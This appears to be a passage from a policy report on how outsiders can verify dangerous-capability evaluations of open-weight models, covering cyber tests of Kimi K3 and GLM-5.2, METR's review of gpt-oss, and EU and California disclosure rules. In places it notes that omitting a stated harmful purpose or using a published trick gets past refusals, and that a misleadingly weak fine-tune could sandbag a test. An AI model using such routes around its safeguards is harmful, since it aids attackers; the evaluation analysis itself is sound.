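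Outsiders often have no adequate developer test to repeat. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and independent researchers evaluated it in April 2026. For such a model, an outside test may be the first public evidence of its risks.

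### Kimi K3 before and after its release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of the model that covered only cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One of its two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn credit for 16 milestones, ranging from simple ones like reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

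The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to TechInformed, the 32 steps begin with exploring the network and attacking a website. The model then steals passwords and moves between machines, later tampers with the company's software supply chain, and finally copies out data.

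The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs | not given | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

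Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models. Reaching step 17 of 32 is probably less than half the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

The one completed run is more informative than the nine failures because it proves that the model can finish the attack, while a failure may only mean that the testers could have set the model up better. Ten runs are too few to say how often it would succeed, because the result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and the runs were independent, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

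The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for an attacker to find. UK AISI / CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to small, poorly defended networks that have known kinds of weakness and that the attacker can already access.

The zero on ExploitBench also needs care, because a model that could achieve full control with 5% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about 12% of the time. Kimi K3 also looks weaker than it might because of the models chosen for comparison. Earlier in July, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, which puts Kimi K3 much closer to those two closed models than to the leaders. The two assessments' figures differ slightly (GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second), but three points hardly affect this comparison.

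The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. Atomic Tasks are self-contained technical problems, CyScenarioBench contains multistage attacks, and FrontierCyber tests whether the model can find weaknesses in real software. Kimi K3 solved several Atomic Tasks and was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge, but it solved nothing in FrontierCyber. GLM-5.2, an earlier model, was also strongest on Atomic Tasks but solved none of the longer attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

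Irregular and the government institutes both put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. Both also found that it could occasionally complete a long attack but couldn't finish the hardest work on real software. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they used different tasks and ran the model differently. However, Irregular gives no overall scores and doesn't say how many attempts the model had, so nobody can tell whether they also agree on the size of the gap with the best closed models. Irregular emphasises that this gap may be shrinking. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, scored zero on CyScenarioBench.

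Neither test settles what Kimi K3 could do after retraining, and neither assessment mentions fine-tuning. The Decoder points out that the model did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. It suggests this may be because Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain little about hacking. This is speculation, but if Kimi K3 did badly because it had seen little material on hacking, an attacker could supply some, and the model might improve considerably.

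### Different answers about GLM-5.2

Outside tests of GLM-5.2 supported one of Z.ai's claims about the model and contradicted another. Z.ai called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. It passed 41.7% of the checks, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. This result is more persuasive than one from another public benchmark because Z.ai could not have trained the model on PortBench's questions.

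Testers seem to disagree about whether GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested it through Z.ai's interface, the model refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks, The Next Web reports. CAISI, which ran the weights itself, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests in its private test, even when the testers used a published trick for getting around refusals.

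The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. CAISI wrote each of its 30 requests to state a harmful or unauthorised purpose. It also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating such a purpose, and the model refused none of them. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so the refusals CAISI found offer little protection.

SaferAI tested the hosted service, but its result probably applies to the weights as well. Any filters a company adds to its service would normally increase refusals, so if the hosted model answers everything in a test, the downloaded one is unlikely to refuse much of it. If the hosted model refuses, that doesn't show the downloaded one would too, because the refusals may come from a filter that isn't part of the weights.

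AISI also could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones after matching Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have had trouble keeping to a long plan. The difference matters for the risk because an attacker might fix the planning problem with better software around the model.

### How the set-up changes the score

Two testers can run the same weights on the same public benchmark and get very different scores. In Meta's comparison for Code World Model, gpt-oss-120b solved at most 27.5% of the Cybench hacking challenges, even with ten attempts at each. In CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench. The two evaluations may have used somewhat different selections of challenges, and CAISI doesn't specify which size of gpt-oss it ran. But Meta's short time limit and basic tools probably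 lowered gpt-oss's score, and may have lowered Code World Model's too.

CAISI ran into the same problem in less dangerous subjects. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without an instruction that Z.ai had written for such questions. CAISI also says its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and the amount of text it lets a model use.

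The software around a model can matter more than the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which AI systems looked for a common flaw that lets users open records they shouldn't see. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two configurations of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. An outsider who ran only the plain model would learn little about what it could do inside a system like Semgrep's.

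Outside testers rarely try as hard as a determined attacker might. AISI made no special effort with the open models, and CAISI left every model's refusals in place. Outside tests like these are therefore much better at refuting a claim that a model is safe than at confirming one.

The choice of benchmark can also change which model looks more dangerous. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test based on publicly known software flaws, and gpt-oss scored 42.2%. On Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, lower than gpt-oss. A developer could have cited Cybench to claim that Kimi K2 Thinking added no cyber risk beyond that of gpt-oss, and a critic could have cited CVE-Bench to dispute the claim.

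### Private tests and unreleased versions

An outsider can't repeat a test without the questions, and many of the most relevant tests, including Meta's bottleneck tasks, are private for good reasons. An outsider can give the model different questions on the same subject, but if the results differ, the developer can say that its test measured something else.

Outsiders may be able to check little of what Moonshot claims about its next model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, while a similar version without this precaution scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber ability.

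With the weights, outsiders can measure how good Kimi K3.1 Pro is at hacking and compare it with other models. This lets them test the most important part of the claim, that the release doesn't advance the frontier. They can also retrain the model to see how easily the missing skill returns. But they can't verify the 9.5-point drop, because they would need both the private benchmark and the version Moonshot kept.

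Private tests by outsiders have a similar drawback, because other laboratories can't check details such as how Irregular scored its challenges. The best available check is a second private test with a similar result, such as The Last Ones for Kimi K3.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A model on a company's website may behave differently from the published weights because the operator may add filters or hidden instructions, or compress the model to save money. CAISI avoided these problems with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on servers it controlled. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its own users, and the two reproduced scores suggested that compression had reduced performance only slightly.

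Comparing a hosted model with its released weights can mislead if several test conditions differ at once. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and tested the published weights on another company's service with no filter and reasoning switched off. If the two behave differently, a reader can't tell whether the filter, the reasoning or the host is responsible. A better comparison would change one of these at a time.

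The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models, which draw on several benchmarks. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

### When the closed model refuses

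Testers often want to compare an open-weight model with the best closed ones, but the closed models may refuse the test tasks. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. According to *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence, Anthropic's models also refused most of the biology tasks set by the research institute RAND, whose researchers did not try to get around the refusals.

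Refusal rates vary so much that ignoring them could reverse a ranking. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the share of dangerous requests refused ranged from under 10% to almost all across 52 open and closed models.

Developers of closed models can solve this problem by switching off their filters for selected testers. OpenAI did so when SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared them with leading open and closed models. For their comparison with Kimi K3, the institutes also had the American models' outer safeguards switched off. An independent laboratory without this access can test an open-weight model but may have nothing reliable to compare it with.

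Testing the models with their safeguards off compares their abilities fairly, but it doesn't show what an attacker could get from them. The public versions of the closed models have their safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests. A weaker open-weight model that always attempts an attack may be more useful to an attacker than a closed model that could complete the simulated attack in seven runs out of ten but refuses to start.

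### Cost and timing

Outsiders need a lot of hardware to repeat tests on the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 data-centre chips, while a single chip of the same kind can hold gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed, but all 2.8 trillion still have to be loaded. Retraining the model takes considerably more memory than running it, so testing a retrained version, the most important test for an open-weight release, is also the hardest for outsiders to afford.

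Running the tests can be cheap when someone else hosts the model, though attackers benefit from the same low prices. AISI estimated that one full run of The Last Ones would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Outside results usually arrive too late to affect the release. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after the model came out. According to its summary, CAISI completed its evaluation of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, but the weights were already public by then.

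The Kimi K3 assessment was faster because it was narrower, and it appeared before Moonshot published the weights, when the company could still have changed its plans. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a more deliberate delay. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access.

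A two-week delay between launching a model and publishing its weights gives outsiders a chance to find a serious problem before the release becomes irreversible. Two weeks would not have been enough for CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2, let alone for a laboratory trial with novices, and a delay helps only if the developer is prepared to act on the findings.

### Chemistry and biology

The British and American assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no score for how well any of these models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only cyberattacks. Its trends report on the most advanced AI systems discusses chemistry and biology, but readers can't reliably infer a particular open-weight model's results from a general trend.

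CAISI came closest with GLM-5.2. It asked the model sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI states that this test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy". It counted the relevant keywords in each answer, so a long, confident answer could score well even if it was wrong. GLM-5.2 also scored 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but those questions are about general science.

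In these assessments, the institutes don't explain why they give no such scores or say whether they have run weapons-related tests privately. A need to keep the questions and answers secret would not normally explain the lack of overall scores.

For now, the public evidence comes from companies and independent researchers. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. RAND tested DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1 on biological tasks, and *Five Things* reports that GLM-5.1 did best. Some of the clearest figures for Kimi K3 are the virology and human-pathogen scores that Meta, a competitor, published with Muse Glimmer.

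## Confidential review and legal duties to disclose

Tests on released weights can't show what a developer found before the release, so outsiders can check that only by seeing the developer's unpublished results. The developer can show them to a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential, or a law can require the developer to show them to a regulator. Everyone else then depends on what the reviewer or regulator publishes.

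### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method of adversarial fine-tuning. METR later published an account of its review, which was meant to help determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past OpenAI's thresholds. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the case for publishing the weights.

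OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, proposed better elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. These limits ruled out proposing a laboratory trial with novices, for example. OpenAI also did not ask METR what might happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker retrained the model. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. This omission is serious for an open-weight model because the start-up might mean no harm and OpenAI could not stop it.

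The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper with preliminary results for o4-mini, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts from tests of an altered o4-mini. According to OpenAI, they could then question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI took their recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. The review therefore came early enough to improve the experiments, but METR had to judge the outcome largely from the published paper.

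According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, bring an independent method and add expertise. METR mostly added expertise, because it criticised OpenAI's tests instead of running its own. It made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. The table shows how many METR considers implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|
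| Bringing out the model's full ability | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Several of these changes improved the evidence. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory protocols. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. METR considered this test especially important because o3, which was close to the "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. OpenAI also trained the altered gpt-oss on protocols containing deliberate errors, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

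METR also asked for graphs showing how biology and cyber scores change with more computing effort per question. OpenAI says it added them for both fields. METR found them for only one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented. OpenAI implemented only three of the eleven recommendations outside the urgent group.

OpenAI's and METR's counts don't match. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The ninth may be the request for clear thresholds, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partially addressed. OpenAI's model card gives no separate figure for METR, only that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If METR made 17, the others made five, and even if all five were urgent, the urgent total would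 be 11, not 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, but outsiders can't check this because neither document lists them all.

### The thresholds METR did not see

The most important disagreement was over what would count as "High". METR asked for clear criteria and the reasons for them, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again when the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

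METR therefore could not tell how close the altered gpt-oss came to the threshold, or confirm that OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. OpenAI did publish one "indicative threshold" in its model card, the expert baseline of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. But it didn't explain whether a model would be rated "High" for exceeding that score alone or would have to exceed other thresholds too.

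The rating could depend on how the test results are combined. A reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, and marked the recommendation urgent. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. Since gpt-oss fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, keeping it also made a rating below "High" easier to defend. OpenAI may well have been right, but readers would need the full decision rule to know how much this choice affected the rating.

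METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not change them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when developers add new tests. It therefore suggests that they regularly share updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Even if the thresholds were confidential, a reviewer could check whether the developer had changed them after the evaluation.

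METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. OpenAI asked for one material change. In its discussion of the thresholds, METR had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considered the contents of drafts confidential. METR removed the passage, disclosed that it had done so, and reports that its conclusions did not change.

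This openness makes METR's account more credible, and METR still criticises OpenAI in the post for not sharing its thresholds. But the missing passage concerned the point METR remained dissatisfied with, and readers can't judge how important it was. A right of approval can also influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer may leave out criticism it expects the developer to reject. If a developer blocked a review entirely, the public might never learn that it had taken place.

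### Standards for independent evaluators

Evaluators can reduce these problems by agreeing on conditions before they start. SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every model assessment. They build on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's announcement of the forum's launch, describes it as a group of leading independent evaluation organisations. According to SecureBio, AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

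The table compares SecureBio's principles with the conditions of METR's review. METR was reviewing a method, so it needed less access to the model than an evaluator running tests.

| Condition | SecureBio's principles | METR's review of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A version close to the one for release, and a request for one without safeguards | Documents and transcripts |
| Choice of method | SecureBio decides | OpenAI limited what METR could recommend |
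| Developer's control over the report | May identify confidential business information for removal | Had to approve the text |
| Removed material | SecureBio says whether it materially affects the conclusions | METR disclosed one change and said it did not affect the conclusions |

SecureBio doesn't allow developers to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, so a developer couldn't remove a high virology score just because it looked bad. This rule might not have prevented the change to METR's post, since OpenAI could have called its draft confidential business information.

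SecureBio may accept payment to cover its costs, but it discloses whether it did and never lets payment depend on the results. When it considers disclosure appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This is better than relying on a summary like the one in OpenAI's model card, which describes SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss in OpenAI's words.

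The principles also protect the tests. SecureBio never shares some of its questions with outsiders, and checks whether models do unexpectedly well on the rest. It gives developers overall statistics instead of results for each task, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. It decides which hazardous material to withhold partly by using BioTIER's list of requests to refuse, and partly by consulting outside experts.

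These are still promises by one evaluator, which also decides when publication is appropriate. An evaluator that depends on developers for early access may hesitate to offend them, even if it takes no money from them. Evaluators could ease this pressure by all insisting on the same conditions, so that a developer could not avoid those conditions by choosing a more compliant reviewer.

### What the EU's AI Office sees

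The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that contains:

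- its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to those risks, with the methods, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

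This is much more than most developers publish. Reed and colleagues found that all three reports they studied were missing something close to the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would fail. Random examples make it harder for a developer to submit only flattering answers, although the AI Office has to trust the developer to choose them randomly.

Signatories may not redact the report to the AI Office unless national security law requires it. They must normally provide it by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, provided the developer immediately sends an interim report with the reasons for release. For an open-weight model, the full test results could reach the AI Office up to three weeks after people start downloading the weights.

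The public gets much less. Signatories must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A developer could probably comply by publishing a verdict and a short explanation, and giving the scores only to the AI Office.

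The Code's testing requirements suit open-weight models fairly well. Testers must put at least as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers could, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to bring them out. Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A signatory that tested an open-weight model only as released would struggle to argue that it had met these requirements. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and find none, or the model qualifies for an exemption.

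The exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different danger. An exempt model needs no outside evaluation and no public summary. This is close to the argument from marginal risk, except that the reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.

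That restriction makes it harder for developers to justify a long series of releases by comparing each with the last. But it also allows comparisons with older models that their developers may have tested poorly. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are both old enough. A developer would still need to know enough about such a model to assess it fully, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

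The Code's greatest weakness for open-weight models is its limited reach, because signing is voluntary. In September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines were not on the list. Any of these seven that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must still meet the AI Act's duties, which have applied since August 2025, but can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

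### What California requires developers to publish

California's law requires developers to publish more and report less to a regulator. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law covers open releases because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying and modification. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

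If a developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part by the time it releases a model. Smaller developers of frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, so they can release the weights without reporting any weapons-risk test.

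The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary of results must be, so a verdict might be enough. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, which gives outsiders a way to tell a redacted result from a test that was never run. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

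SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because an existing open-weight model already gives the same dangerous answers.

The computing threshold excludes many open-weight models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a common training format. Even at that speed throughout, the total would be:

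2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second ≈ 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is less than a tenth of California's threshold, and probably also below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts too, but it would have had to be enormous to reach California's threshold. It is therefore likely that neither law would have required the best-documented weapons-risk test of an open-weight model.

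Small models fall even further below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, would have to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kimi K3 is much larger but uses only 104 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

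Meta, Google and OpenAI easily exceed the revenue threshold, so the full duties would apply to any of their open-weight models above the computing threshold. The definition of a developer has no geographical limit, but California might struggle to enforce the law against a Chinese company with no business in the state.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a false "low risk" verdict could be illegal. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer that gained $10 million from a false verdict would still profit after paying a single $1 million fine. Damage to its reputation might matter more than the fine.

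The law doesn't require an outside audit either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires large developers to explain their approach to outside assessments and report the extent of any outside involvement, which may be none.

The table compares the duties in the two texts as they apply to a large developer.

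| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the regulator receive? | A full report with all relevant results | Confidential summaries of risks from the developer's internal use |
| What must the developer publish? | A high-level summary, unless the model is exempt | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| What may it remove from the public version? | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties |
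| Must it explain removals? | No such duty | Yes, as far as is safe |
| When is the report due? | By release, or up to 15 business days later | By release |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also applies to large developers. It requires them to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that withholds a result before then does not break its publication rules.

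### Publishing a fingerprint of thresholds or results

A developer can prove that it set a threshold before a test without revealing the threshold at the time. It needs a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The string therefore works as a fingerprint of the file. The developer would proceed as follows:

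1. Before testing, it writes down the tests, the thresholds and the rule for combining them.
2. It adds a long random number to the document and keeps both secret.
3. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it in a place where it can't change the date, such as a public register.
4. After the test, it shows the document and the random number to a reviewer or to the public.
5. They compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches.

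The developer publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the document, r is the random number, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two. The random number keeps short documents secret. Without it, if the document contained only a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, an outsider could compute all 1,001 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number creates far too many combinations to try.

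OpenAI could have addressed one of METR's concerns about gpt-oss by publishing a fingerprint of its thresholds before the experiments and later showing METR the thresholds in confidence. METR could then have confirmed that OpenAI had not changed them, though it would still have had to judge whether they were sensible.

A fingerprint shows only that a document existed before a certain date, not that its contents are true. A developer could register an invented score. It could also register ten documents with different thresholds and later reveal the most convenient one. A register that accepts only one document per model and test would prevent this, unless the developer could get around it by renaming the model. The developer may also never reveal the document, which would be a reason for suspicion.

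Fingerprints are especially useful for open-weight models because the weights are files too. A reviewer who tests a model before its release can publish the fingerprint of the weights, and anyone who downloads them can then check whether the developer changed them after the review. This would not work if the developer compressed or converted the files after the review, unless the reviewer had tested that version.

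No developer appears to have publicly used this method for the thresholds or results of a weapons-risk test. OpenAI told METR about registered thresholds, but neither METR's account nor the gpt-oss model card mentions a fingerprint.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Before a release, a developer may not want to give an evaluator the weights, and the evaluator may not want to give the developer its questions. They can use a computer with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

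1. The developer and the evaluator inspect a test program and agree on what it may report, for example only the overall score.
2. The computer loads the program into the protected area. The chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the agreed program.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions and answers, all encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
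5. The program runs the test and issues a signed statement with the score and the fingerprints of the weights and questions. It then deletes everything else.
6. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare their fingerprint with the one in the statement.

The statement is evidence that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. It is stronger than a developer's unsupported claim because the developer couldn't have changed the score or substituted another model without breaking the protection. The public also learns the result without seeing any hazardous questions.

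Both sides must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the program they inspected. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections on such chips, particularly when they have physical access to the machine. The method also can't show that the questions measure anything important or that the testers brought out the model's full ability. A developer could fine-tune a copy half-heartedly and load it, and the signed score would be correct but misleadingly low.

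Some weapons-risk tests would also be difficult to run this way. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but an expert or another AI model has to mark long ones. The expert would have to see the answers, and the second model would have to fit inside the protected area. Web searches during a test could reveal the questions to outsiders. A very large model such as Kimi K3 would need many protected chips working together.

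For an open-weight model, this arrangement is useful mainly before release. Afterwards, an evaluator needs it only to test the developer's own fine-tuned copies, which usually stay secret.

The EU Code mentions trusted execution environments as a way to protect unreleased weights from theft, but not as a way to test them. Researchers have demonstrated confidential testing on a small scale, but no developer appears to have published a weapons-risk result obtained with it.
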